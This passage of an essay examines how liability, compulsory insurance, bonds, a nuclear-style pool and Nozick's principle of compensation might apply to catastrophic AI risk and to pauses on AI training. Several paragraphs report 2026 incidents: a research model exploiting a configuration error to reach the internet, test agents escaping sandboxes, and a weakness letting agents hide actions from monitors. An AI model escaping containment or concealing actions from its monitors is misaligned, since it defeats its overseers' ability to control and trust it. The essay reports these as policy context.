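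The largest developers are worth far more than $50 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most he thinks insurers will cover for one company. He works for a firm that insures AI, so he has a stake in the subject. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

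But much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, its algorithms and the profits investors expect, and a disaster might destroy that value before any victim reached a court. Trout puts the net assets of each of the four giants in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so damage of $1 trillion would exceed what any one of them has.

### Liability without proof of fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks American courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI. He points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that you can already recover damages if your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, even if your neighbour took reasonable precautions. The law treats keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous because it is uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. Training the most powerful AI systems is also uncommon, even though millions of people use AI every day.

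Strict liability suits Nozick's theory, in which a boundary crossing creates a debt whether or not anyone was careless. It also suits Fried's idea that people may trade similar risks. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) bases the case for strict liability partly on the legal theorist George Fletcher's test of whether one person imposes far more risk on others than they impose on him. Two drivers impose similar risks on each other, but an AI developer imposes far more risk on a herder than the herder imposes on the developer.

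Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness from records that only the developer holds. But strict liability would not increase the amount a company can pay, so the company worth $50 billion would still face only $0.5 billion of expected liability.

### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a separate remedy for damage too large for a developer to pay for. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to collect some of the liability for a catastrophe in advance. If a system caused a small accident that its victims could sue over, the developer would also pay for having risked a larger disaster.

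In the example above, the uncollectible part of the expected harm is 1% of $950 billion, or $9.5 billion. If the same system had a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident first, a court would have to add $9.5 billion ÷ 0.2 = $47.5 billion to the damages for that accident, which would take almost everything the company owned. If the company could expect ten small accidents, the court would need to add only $950 million to the damages for each. The method therefore works best when small accidents are frequent, and poorly when a system is likely to cause a disaster without causing smaller accidents first.

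Punitive damages for small accidents also give developers a reason to prevent those accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. In an online reply to this objection, Weil agreed that it was a real problem. He would award punitive damages only where the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, since monitors that could have caught the agents early would also help against a more dangerous escape. A chatbot giving a customer the wrong price for a flight would not qualify.

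Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's plan:

- Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the American constitution's guarantee of due process.
- Small accidents that reliably go with uninsurable disasters might be hard to find.
- Courts would estimate the connection case by case, with wildly varying results.
- The signal to developers would be so indirect that some might prefer to spend the money on better lawyers.

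A follower of Nozick would object that the victim of the small accident would receive billions of dollars for a danger that everyone had faced, while the others would get nothing. Weil's damages would also be a prohibition in Nozick's sense, unless they counted as a late payment to everyone at risk.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested liability rules for a more specific danger, that an AI system might suddenly become far more powerful, known as "foom". According to Bayesian Investor's *Foom Liability* (2023), he was partly responding to calls for a pause. The blogger's first reaction was that Hanson's rules would amount to a nearly total ban on artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people at most tasks. If the damages are large enough to reflect the possible harm, a company that takes them seriously may conclude that it cannot afford to build the system. Hanson could answer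 that a company confident in its safety would still go ahead under his rules, whereas a pause would stop it regardless.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can turn a distant, uncertain liability into a yearly premium, but a company that could not pay the full damages has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover against a 1% annual risk would be $10 billion. If the company could pay only $50 billion in damages itself, 95% of that premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. So governments often make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers.

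*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes a man with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium, so he is less likely to take the risk for a trivial gain. If the insurer can see how careful he is, he also has a stronger reason to take care. Reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point would lower his premium by $500, but would lower his expected liability by only $100 if he were uninsured.

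If an insurer can't see how careful a developer is, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the insurer pays for any accidents. Insurance then makes the developer more careless, an effect economists call moral hazard. Shavell also finds that compulsory insurance can stop people who ought to go ahead. Someone may expect the benefits of her work to exceed the harm she risks but be unable to afford the premium, perhaps because the benefits will arrive only later. A small laboratory working on a new medicine could easily be in that position.

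A much greater difficulty for AI is that nobody sells enough cover. If the company worth $50 billion bought $20 billion of insurance at a fair price, it would pay a premium of $0.2 billion and could still lose its own assets. Its expected cost would rise from $0.5 billion to about $0.7 billion, while the expected harm would be $10 billion. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, so a single disaster costing $1 trillion would use up nearly all of it.

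Trout nevertheless favours a mandate, mainly because he thinks insurers could make developers more careful. He argues that developers neglect safety for several reasons besides a lack of money. They are racing for customers, their rivals can copy whatever they learn about safety, and the founders who succeed may be those who most underestimate the danger. An insurer with its own money at risk could inspect them, charge reckless companies more, and refuse to cover those without basic safeguards. Insurers already require many companies to protect their accounts with more than a password.

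Trout thinks an insurance mandate would change little if it required a wide range of companies to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers could satisfy it through captives, which are insurance companies they own. He would instead require only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each for named catastrophes, and would not let them use captives.

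He admits that nobody may be willing to sell this cover. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the amount covered, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Governments could then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or force insurance companies to provide the cover together.

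At an annual premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford. But that cover would pay for only 0.2% of $1 trillion in damage, so almost all the benefit would have to come from the insurer preventing accidents. Legal scholars still argue about how often insurers reduce harm and how often they just help their customers avoid liability.

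### Bonds and shareholders

A bond is a sum that a developer deposits with a third party before starting a project. The money goes to the victims if the project does damage, and back to the developer if it does not. Shavell's study of minimum assets is not about bonds as such, but it suggests a reason to prefer them to insurance. Requiring people to have a certain amount of money keeps out those with the least to lose. The others still have a reason to be careful, because they pay for their own accidents, so nobody has to measure how careful they are.

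A bond also prevents owners from emptying a company before its victims can sue. But it can't raise the company's expected liability above $0.5 billion, because a company worth $50 billion has at most $50 billion to deposit. It would also be hard to decide when to return the money, because a criminal might use a stolen AI model ten years after its release.

Making shareholders liable would make more money available for compensation. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If they had to cover the remaining $950 billion in proportion to their holdings, someone who owned 1% of the company would owe $9.5 billion. Some shareholders would go bankrupt too, but the threat would make investors examine the company's risks before buying shares.

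A libertarian has reason to take shareholder liability seriously. A bank that lends to a company agrees to claim only the company's assets, but a stranger whose savings were stolen by the company's AI agent did not agree to that limit. But a pensioner with ten shares did not choose to release the agent, so she may not have crossed anyone's boundary. Her liability would also be hard to price, and careful investors might leave the shares to people who had nothing to lose. Making lenders liable has a similar problem. Shavell notes that it can reduce the borrower's care, as an insurance premium paid in advance can, by leaving the borrower with less of its own money at stake.

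### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power once presented much the same problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts that American companies were reluctant to invest in reactors because an accident might cost more than they could pay. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined strict liability for reactor operators with private and public insurance, and made the federal government the backstop. In the system that developed from it, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute.

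Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI disasters, in which developers' liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Exclusive liability means that victims would sue the developer and not its suppliers or customers, so several insurers would not have to set aside money for the same accident. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits liability, so a legal limit well above what developers could pay would be an improvement if they had to insure up to it. He doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful, though it would lead to less AI development.

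The nuclear precedent supports his hopes for inspection. American Nuclear Insurers, the main insurer, sends nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums to what they find. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once showed a company's board and the federal regulator warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But nuclear plants are few, large and slow to change. An insurer could know a reactor well after thirty years of visits, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that people may disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

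The arrangement raises two problems for Nozick. First, if twenty developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion after a disaster, they could raise $200 billion, but the victims of a $1 trillion disaster would still lose $800 billion. If the law barred the victims from suing for the rest, it would be making them pay for the developers' freedom. If taxpayers covered the rest, the state would be forcing some people to pay for others' risks. Second, a careful developer would have to pay for a reckless rival's accident, although she had crossed nobody's boundary. She might join such a pool voluntarily to reassure her customers, but on Nozick's view her competitors would have no right to make her join.

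A government that provides the backstop could at least charge for it. Trout points out that the American government once set its fees for nuclear cover in proportion to a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. He would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts' estimates of the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward experts whose answers proved more common than the other experts had predicted. A developer's own answers might not count towards its fee.

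Like Soares's apocalypse insurance, the fee would be due before any disaster. But the government would collect the money and spend some of it on safety research. Under Nozick's theory, the money belongs to the people at risk, although they might benefit more from the research than from a cheque for a few dollars.

### What insurance covers now

Most insurance against AI accidents in 2026 comes from policies that were written for other purposes and do not mention AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call this silent coverage. A policy against professional mistakes might pay if an AI assistant gave bad advice, and a general liability policy might pay if a robot injured somebody. Insurers have not charged for these risks, and one facing a large claim might deny that the policy covered it.

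Trout thought in 2025 that existing insurance policies would cover most of the small accidents seen so far, but not catastrophes. Nearly all policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also limit the payment for any one mistake, however many people it hurts.

As their losses grow, insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly from their policies. Some now sell policies that explicitly cover it, but Trout and colleagues describe these as early and inconsistent. They believe that companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared their data on accidents and agreed on standards. Several contributors to the paper work for insurers or AI developers that would benefit from such a market. Trout and colleagues also warn that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business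 uses, so one defect could lead to claims from many businesses at once.

Businesses seem to want insurance for AI. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for advanced AI. In another, about 60% said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors. Insurers may be too relaxed about its risks. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

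The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can owe damages for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. That year, California barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system had caused the harm autonomously.

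These measures make it easier to win a case, but they don't ensure that a developer can pay. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, along with strict liability and punitive damages. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, most critics of his proposals doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would accept his ideas.

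### Insurance as a kind of licence

Liability and insurance might seem to suit libertarians better than licensing. No official decides in advance which systems are safe, developers remain free to act if they will pay for the consequences, and insurers who misjudge a risk lose their own money. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers create risks for other people. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill the gaps until governments write proper regulations.

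Strict liability arguably suits libertarians best, because it restricts nobody who does no damage. Under compulsory insurance, a developer who trains a model without cover breaks the law even if the model never hurts anyone, which is the feature of such rules that troubled Nozick. She can work only if an insurer agrees to cover her, and Trout expects that only one insurer would offer cover under the mandate he prefers. If a government agency turned her away, she could at least appeal to a court or campaign against the agency. A private monopoly might not have to explain its refusal, though a mutual insurer would give her a vote if it let her join.

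The price of cover may also be mostly guesswork. Insurers have done well with risks they recognised, even uncertain ones. Trout notes that American cyber insurers remained profitable in 2017, when the NotPetya attack led to insured losses of about $3 billion. They did much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as the pandemic. If the true yearly chance of a claim on an AI policy is 1% and the premium is 10% of the cover, $9 of every $10 the developer pays is for the insurer's ignorance. An insurer could reply that a buyer's confidence in her own safety is no evidence that the risk is low, and that uncertainty about a catastrophe is a real cost to whoever has to pay for it.

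Requiring developers to insure against the full $1 trillion would be a ban, since nobody would sell the policy. Even if someone did, a 10% premium would cost $100 billion a year, twice what the example company is worth. Trout calls halting all AI development for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory. People who think the danger is extreme may see the insurers' refusal as an accurate judgment of the risk, but insurers also refuse risks that are merely unfamiliar, so their refusal is weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

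The government would also have to enforce the mandate. It would have to decide who needs cover, how much, against which disasters and from which insurers, and it would have to catch developers who train models secretly or move abroad, and stop them by force. Insurers may also want more regulation than the mandate requires. For example, they helped to promote the airbag and then lobbied for a law that required it.

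Trout's ban on captive insurers goes far beyond Nozick's concern, which was people who could not pay. Alphabet could pay a $2 billion claim many times over, so that concern does not justify making it buy insurance from another company. Trout would require this because he thinks a company that insures itself will not correct its own overconfidence. He may well be right, but that is a reason to supervise rich and poor developers alike. The more modest rule that Shavell studies, which lets people use their own assets in place of insurance, fits Nozick's concern better.

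Even that rule would stop the student in her bedroom if it applied to every program that might do damage. Limiting it to programs above some level of danger would bring back the problem of choosing a threshold. Nozick's solution is to let people forbid some uninsured risks, as long as they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.

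## Compensating those who are forbidden to develop AI

If an epileptic's neighbours forbid him to drive, he must hire a chauffeur or take taxis for their safety, and Nozick thinks they should compensate him for this (p. 79). If a government forbids a developer to train a model, she can make a similar complaint, since her model, like his driving, might never have hurt anyone. But Nozick does not think that everyone who is forbidden to do something dangerous is owed compensation, and most developers resemble the people he excludes.

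### The epileptic and the manufacturer

If a man wants to play Russian roulette on you, you may stop him in self-defence without compensating him. If a factory owner wants to use a cheap but very risky process, her neighbours may forbid it without compensating her for lost profits, even if nothing would have gone wrong. Nozick needs a principle that explains why the epileptic is owed compensation but these two are not.

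Nozick first looks at the kind of act. Almost everyone drives, and a person who can't drive in a society built around cars is at a serious disadvantage. The epileptic wants to do a normal, important thing that happens to be more dangerous when he does it. Playing Russian roulette on strangers and using an unusually dangerous process are not part of normal life.

But every act fits many descriptions (p. 82). Russian roulette is a dangerous way of having fun, the risky process is a dangerous way of earning a living, and everyone may have fun and earn a living in some form. Training a powerful AI model is writing software, which millions of people do, but it is also building a system that its makers do not fully understand, which few companies do. The developer resembles the epileptic on the first description and the manufacturer on the second.

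Nozick therefore considers the situation in which the ban leaves a person, rather than the banned act alone. If the risky process were the only way someone could earn a living, perhaps his neighbours should compensate him after all. Nozick even extends this to a man who can enjoy nothing except playing Russian roulette on others with a gun of 100,000 chambers, though he grants that the example is extravagant. But he thinks a manufacturer who loses only his most profitable option has no claim to compensation, because the manufacturer can still make money in other ways. This holds even if everyone else may pursue their best option.

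This leads Nozick to the principle of compensation. People who try to make themselves safer by forbidding others to do things that only might cause harm must compensate those others for the disadvantages the ban causes them (pp. 82–83).

### Worse off but not disadvantaged

A person is disadvantaged, in Nozick's sense, if the ban leaves her badly placed compared with the normal situation of others. This is a much narrower condition than being worse off than she would have been without the ban. Suppose a ban destroys a company that its founder could have sold for $20 million. She spends four months without an income and then takes a job at $150,000 a year. Full compensation would be many millions of dollars. Under Nozick's principle, she might receive only $50,000 to cover the four months, since her new job leaves her better placed than most people.

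Nozick admits that he has no theory of disadvantage. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, infers what such a theory would have to look like from Nozick's treatment of the independents, who receive the dominant agency's protection in place of the right to punish its clients themselves. Some independents may enjoy hunting down people who have wronged them, and protection does not replace that enjoyment. Since Nozick thinks the agency has still compensated them for their disadvantage, Handfield concludes that Nozick measures disadvantage objectively, by a standard that ignores how much a particular person minds the prohibition.

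Handfield suggests that an objective standard of compensation might be fair whenever money can easily replace what someone has lost. A court may force a debtor to hand over $100,000 in banknotes, but most people think it may not force him to work as his creditor's slave. One banknote is as good as another, whereas hardly anything can replace a person's freedom of movement. Handfield concedes that this seems to beg the question against a person who says that nothing can replace what he has lost. Many AI researchers regard their work as a vocation, and they could say this about their work.

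### What a developer may charge for stopping

Nozick's complaint that full compensation gives one party the whole gain seems to apply to bans too. The people who want a ban know which person they want to stop, so they could negotiate with her and pay whatever she demanded. Nozick answers that an agreement not to endanger people differs from an ordinary sale (pp. 84–86).

In a productive exchange, the buyer ends up better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him. A shopkeeper who hires a security guard benefits in this way, but one who pays gangsters not to burn down his shop is no better off than if the gangsters did not exist. Nozick adds a second test, which is whether the shopkeeper would be worse off if everyone knew that such payments were impossible, and the one who pays gangsters would not be.

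An exchange can be productive even if you would be better off without the other party. Your neighbour may want to put up a hideous building on his own land, which he has a right to do. You would be better off if he did not exist, but paying him to drop the plan is still a productive exchange, unless he never wanted the building and invented the plan to extract money from you. Nozick treats blackmail similarly. An author who discovers a secret may charge the person it concerns for the royalties she gives up by leaving it out of her book, but not for the full value of her silence.

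Handfield distinguishes three levels of payment. Someone whose activity benefits the buyer can claim the price they would have reached by bargaining. Someone who threatens others only to be paid for stopping can claim nothing. Nozick's independents fall between these. Other people would be better off without them, but they have their own reasons for acting, so they can claim compensation only for disadvantages.

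Suppose a company expects to earn $5 billion from a system that might kill people, and the public would pay up to $30 billion to stop it. Ordinary bargaining would give the company something between $5 billion and $30 billion. Under Nozick's principle, the company's loss does not include what it could have charged for stopping. If its owners have other ways to make a good living, it cannot claim the $5 billion either.

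The answer changes if the system threatens nobody's rights. A guild of translators might pay a company not to release a translation program. The program would take away their clients but cross no boundary, so the company could hold out for the highest price the guild would pay. A developer can therefore charge more for sparing people's jobs than for sparing their lives, because she had no right to take their lives.

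### A right to forbid, provided you pay

An obvious objection to the principle is that if you have a right to forbid an act, you owe nothing for forbidding it, and if you have no such right, you should stop forbidding it rather than pay. Nozick replies that this overlooks a third possibility, that you have a right to forbid the act "but only provided you compensate those to whom it is forbidden" (p. 83).

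Conditional rights are common. A farmer may let walkers cross his field provided they shut the gate, and a walker who leaves it open has no right to be there. So the reply shows that the principle is coherent, but not that it is true, and several critics thought the dilemma survived. The philosopher Jeffrey Paul argued that if an independent's risky conduct violates rights, stopping him is ordinary defence and he is owed no compensation, and if it doesn't, stopping him violates his rights. Robert Paul Wolff added that an agency forbids only methods it considers improper, so in its view the independents have lost nothing.

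According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's answer depends on the legal distinction between property rules and liability rules. A property rule lets an owner refuse any offer for what she owns, while a liability rule lets others take it without her consent as long as they compensate her for the loss. If only a liability rule protects the right to take moderate risks, a government may take that right from a developer and compensate her. But this weakens rights a great deal. The same reasoning would let a state tax people and compensate them with police protection, which is a much shorter argument for the minimal state than Nozick's.

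Nozick warns that the principle is not ordinary compensation for a boundary crossing, since it makes up only a person's disadvantages (pp. 86–87). This limit saves him from saying that anyone may take any right and pay for it, but it leaves a gap in his argument. The epileptic deserves payment because he may be harmless, but the factory owner's process may be harmless too. Nozick compensates the epileptic but not the factory owner because the owner can better afford the loss, which is an odd reason for someone who denies that the state may take from the rich to help the poor.

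Warren quotes the anarchist Randy Barnett, who objects that compensation does not make aggression permissible, whereas a purchase price makes an exchange permissible because both parties agree to it. Warren thinks Nozick implicitly admits that the ban is morally questionable by demanding compensation for it. Another anarchist, Roy Childs, mocked the idea of compensating independents for their lost independence with the services of the state they object to.

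A government might likewise offer a start-up free use of an approved rival's model in return for abandoning its own. That would satisfy someone who only wanted a tool, but not a founder who thought the rival's model was more dangerous. The philosopher David Miller similarly argued that independents who reasonably trust their own methods more than the agency's would not consider themselves fully compensated by a method they distrust.

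### The voluntary pauses of 2026

None of this applies to a developer who stops voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It had already halted some training for two weeks, following the attack on Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents it set to attack its own defences during the September pause escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exposed and resumed training on October 1.

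The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also barred its research systems from the internet, and that the tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

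Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, but neither promise requires a company to stop work.

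OpenAI may have lost a lot of money in those eleven days, but nobody had forbidden it to train, so nobody owed it compensation. It was also fixing a danger it had created. Its customers had no claim either, unless a contract promised them a new model by a certain date. If several developers agreed to pause together, each would have consented to its own loss.

A pause under threat is harder to classify. Suppose a government tells a developer to stop or face a law that will close her laboratory without compensation. If the government would owe her compensation for closing it, the threat is an attempt to stop her without paying, and she should be able to claim that compensation if she stops. A warning that customers will leave gives her no such claim, because customers may leave whenever they like.

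### Who could claim under a compulsory pause

Suppose that for two years a government forbids anyone to train a model more capable than today's best, but lets companies keep selling their existing models. This ban is milder than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which has no end date.

If Alphabet were forbidden to develop AI, it would lose an opportunity worth billions of dollars but keep its search engine, advertising business and data centres. Like Nozick's manufacturer, it could claim no compensation. A company that sells only AI would have almost as weak a claim, since it could keep selling its existing models. If it went bankrupt because it had borrowed heavily against future models, its lenders would lose money, but they could not claim compensation either, because nobody would have forbidden them to do anything.

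A start-up with no other product might have to close. In Nozick's theory, rights belong to people rather than companies, so what matters is how the closure affects its founders and staff. Founders who find other work are worse off but not disadvantaged. A founder who mortgaged her house and loses it may have a claim to compensation, since most people do not lose their homes because the law has closed their business. She could ask for enough to keep her housed, but not for the fortune she expected to make.

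Most researchers at leading companies could easily find other work. On Handfield's reading, they could claim no compensation for losing work they love. But a foreign researcher might have to leave the country if she lost the job her visa depended on, and a doctoral student might have to abandon a thesis after four years. These losses are more like the epileptic's than Alphabet's are.

Open-weight developers publish the internal parameters of their models so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Many do this for free, so a pause would cost them little income. They could no longer publish their best models, but could still publish weaker ones. As long as the limit is high, they would probably be no worse off than other people. If the government set it so low that it covered the programs students write for their courses, the pause would interfere with something almost as normal as driving,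 and a great many people could claim compensation.

Compensation also depends on how dangerous the work is. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Nozick, people may ban reckless activity without compensation, must leave alone activity about as safe as their own, and owe compensation only for banning activity in between. A developer whose project had a 10% chance of killing everyone would then have no claim, however poor the pause left her. A careful developer might have one, but a general pause exists partly because nobody can reliably tell careful developers from reckless ones. The careful developer is then in the epileptic's position, though only if the pause also disadvantages her.

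Patients may lose the most. If a pause delays a cancer drug by two years, some people will die who would have lived. Under the principle they are owed nothing, because the government has not forbidden them to do anything risky, and they had no right that anyone invent the drug. They are also no worse off than is normal, since nobody has the drug now. Many people will think it badly wrong to cover a laid-off programmer's rent but give a dying woman nothing. Defenders of the theory can say that it covers only what people may be forced to pay, and that supporters of a pause are free to fund medical research with safer systems. A government could also exempt narrow medical programs, which would shorten the delay and reduce the number of people with claims to compensation.

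### Who pays

Those who impose a ban to make themselves safer must compensate the people it disadvantages. Nozick thinks this requirement keeps them from imposing bans too readily. If the extra safety is worth less to them than the disadvantages they would have to compensate, they will be unable or unwilling to pay enough, and the ban "as is proper in this case, will not be imposed" (p. 83).

If a worldwide pause disadvantaged 100,000 people by an average of $50,000 each, compensating them would cost $5 billion, or about 63 cents for every person alive. If people valued their lives at $1 million each, the pause would be worth that cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 1.6 million. If developers could instead claim full compensation, and the pause lowered the value of their companies by $2 trillion, it would have to reduce the risk by more than one in 4,000 to be worth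 the cost.

A pause that made the world noticeably safer would pass either test. But almost any measurable gain in safety passes the test Nozick actually proposes, so that test gives rich developers little protection against a needless ban. It does rule out a pause that achieves nothing, for example because developers in other countries take over the work. The public would also be willing to pay less for a pause with every useful product it delayed, so the patients who can claim no compensation would at least have some influence on whether the pause goes ahead.

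Nozick's test depends on what people can afford. A thousand poor herders might dread a nearby factory but be unable to raise the $2 million they would owe its owner for closing it. Nozick seems committed to letting the factory run, unless its owner has other ways to make a living, in which case they owe him nothing. This is a smaller problem for a pause on AI, because most of the people owed compensation live in rich countries whose citizens could easily pay. If Americans alone paid the $5 billion, they would pay about $15 each. They could not charge Kenyans a share, though Kenyans would be safer too, because Nozick denies that people owe anything for benefits they never asked for.

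Within a country, Nozick would have the protective agency's clients pay the compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on his view this is not redistribution, because the clients' higher fees pay for compensation without which the ban would be impermissible. A client who thought AI harmless could leave the agency, but a taxpayer who thought so would still have to pay.

Compensation may also encourage the behavior it is meant to stop. Warren points out that if Nozick's agency offers cheap protection to people who refuse to join, its clients have a reason to leave and wait for the discount. Similarly, someone might set up an AI company in the hope that the government would pay her to close it. Nozick would give her nothing if that was her only motive, but motives are hard to prove. Paying only for disadvantages is a better safeguard than judging motives, because people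 have little reason to make themselves poor to receive $50,000.

### American law on regulatory takings

The United States Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can destroy the value of property even if the owner keeps it, and courts call this a regulatory taking if the regulation goes far enough. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court ruled for a company that state law had stopped from mining coal beneath people's houses, though the law was meant to keep the houses from sinking.

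Later decisions come closer to Nozick's treatment of the manufacturer. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused permission because the station was a landmark. The Court weighed the economic effect on the owners, their investment expectations and the character of the government's action. It held that the city owed them nothing, partly because they could still run the station at a reasonable profit. Like Nozick, the Court did not think that losing the most profitable option was enough to require compensation.

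*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) concerned an owner who had paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots before a new law stopped him from building houses on them. The Court held that a rule which removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, which requires compensation, unless existing law already forbade that use. For example, it said that a company would be owed no compensation if it were ordered to remove a nuclear plant that turned out to stand on an earthquake fault. A government that wanted to close a dangerous AI laboratory would surely cite that example.

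The American government would probably owe developers little or no compensation for a two-year pause on training. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court remarked that owners of goods other than land should expect that new regulations might make their property worthless, and a developer's assets are mostly chips, software and data. *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. The Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, even if it stops all development while it lasts.

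Takings law protects property, whereas Nozick's principle protects people from being disadvantaged, so the two can give opposite answers. If a regulation made a millionaire's plot of land worthless, he could recover its market value under takings law even if he owned ten other plots and was not disadvantaged. A researcher who lost her job and visa because of a ban on AI development would be disadvantaged, but she would recover nothing under takings law because neither is property the government has taken.

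The law also leaves out the test that Nozick thought would prevent needless bans. Voters who can stop a risky activity without paying anybody don't have to consider whether their extra safety is worth the loss to the people they stop. They might support a useless pause as readily as a useful one. A charge of $15 each would have given them at least a small reason to find out whether the pause was useful.

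## Restraining people before they do wrong

A compulsory pause would stop developers who have never hurt anyone and perhaps never would. Nozick calls such measures preventive restraint (p. 142), meaning any restriction on people that aims to lower the risk that they will violate others' rights. In the most extreme kind, preventive detention, a state locks a man up because it predicts that he will commit a crime. But the definition also covers orders to report to an official once a week, rules that keep some people out of certain places at certain hours, and gun control.

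Nozick's category of preventive restraint does not cover laws against publishing the plans of bank alarms. He doesn't say why, but the reason seems to be that such a law is meant to prevent crimes by burglars, not by the publisher. By the same reasoning, a rule that stops a developer from publishing a model because criminals might use it is not a preventive restraint on her.

Nozick thinks libertarians would condemn too much if they condemned all preventive restraint on the grounds that it limits people who may never do wrong. Every legal system that forbids private justice relies on prevention, since it stops even someone who has identified the right culprit by reading tea leaves. Anyone who believes such a system can be just must therefore accept some prevention. Rothbard, who allowed force only against an overt act, could reply that no such system is just. Nozick can't, because he thinks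 one can be. He admits he doesn't know whether there is a difference in justice between the restraints that alarm people and the ones the law depends on.

### Arming and attacking

Nozick's best suggestion comes from his discussion of war (pp. 126–129). If country Y is about to attack country X, X may strike first. But X may not attack merely because Y is growing stronger and strong countries often start wars. Nozick shows that this difference doesn't depend on the first danger being more probable. Suppose neutral experts think there is a 5% chance that Y, once it has built up its army, will attack X within ten years. Suppose instead that Y has begun the countdown on a new device that has a 5% chance of conquering X and will otherwise do nothing. X may destroy the device but may not attack the army, even though the probabilities are equal.

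Once the countdown has begun, the harm will happen without any further decision by anyone in Y, whereas the army will hurt nobody unless someone later decides to use it. Nozick therefore suggests that people may not forbid an act that is harmless without a further major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. We can apply this further-decision test by imagining that the person was "fixed unalterably against" wrongdoing. Others may forbid the act if the danger would remain and is serious enough, but not if it would disappear.

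Nozick also mentions stricter principles. One would let people forbid only the last wrong decision that the harm requires, and another would make them wait until the wrongdoer has passed the last point at which he could turn back. If a man has decided to poison a reservoir, the police could arrest him under the first principle when he buys the ingredients for the poison. Under the strictest, they would have to wait until he was about to pour it in.

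One objection is that X may be too weak to defend itself by the time Y decides to attack. Nozick answers that if Y has good reasons for arming and is not committed to doing wrong, it is "not absurd" to say that X must leave Y alone, even if this makes X somewhat less safe. He needs this answer because otherwise a protective agency could forbid people from joining its rivals.

### Resort detention

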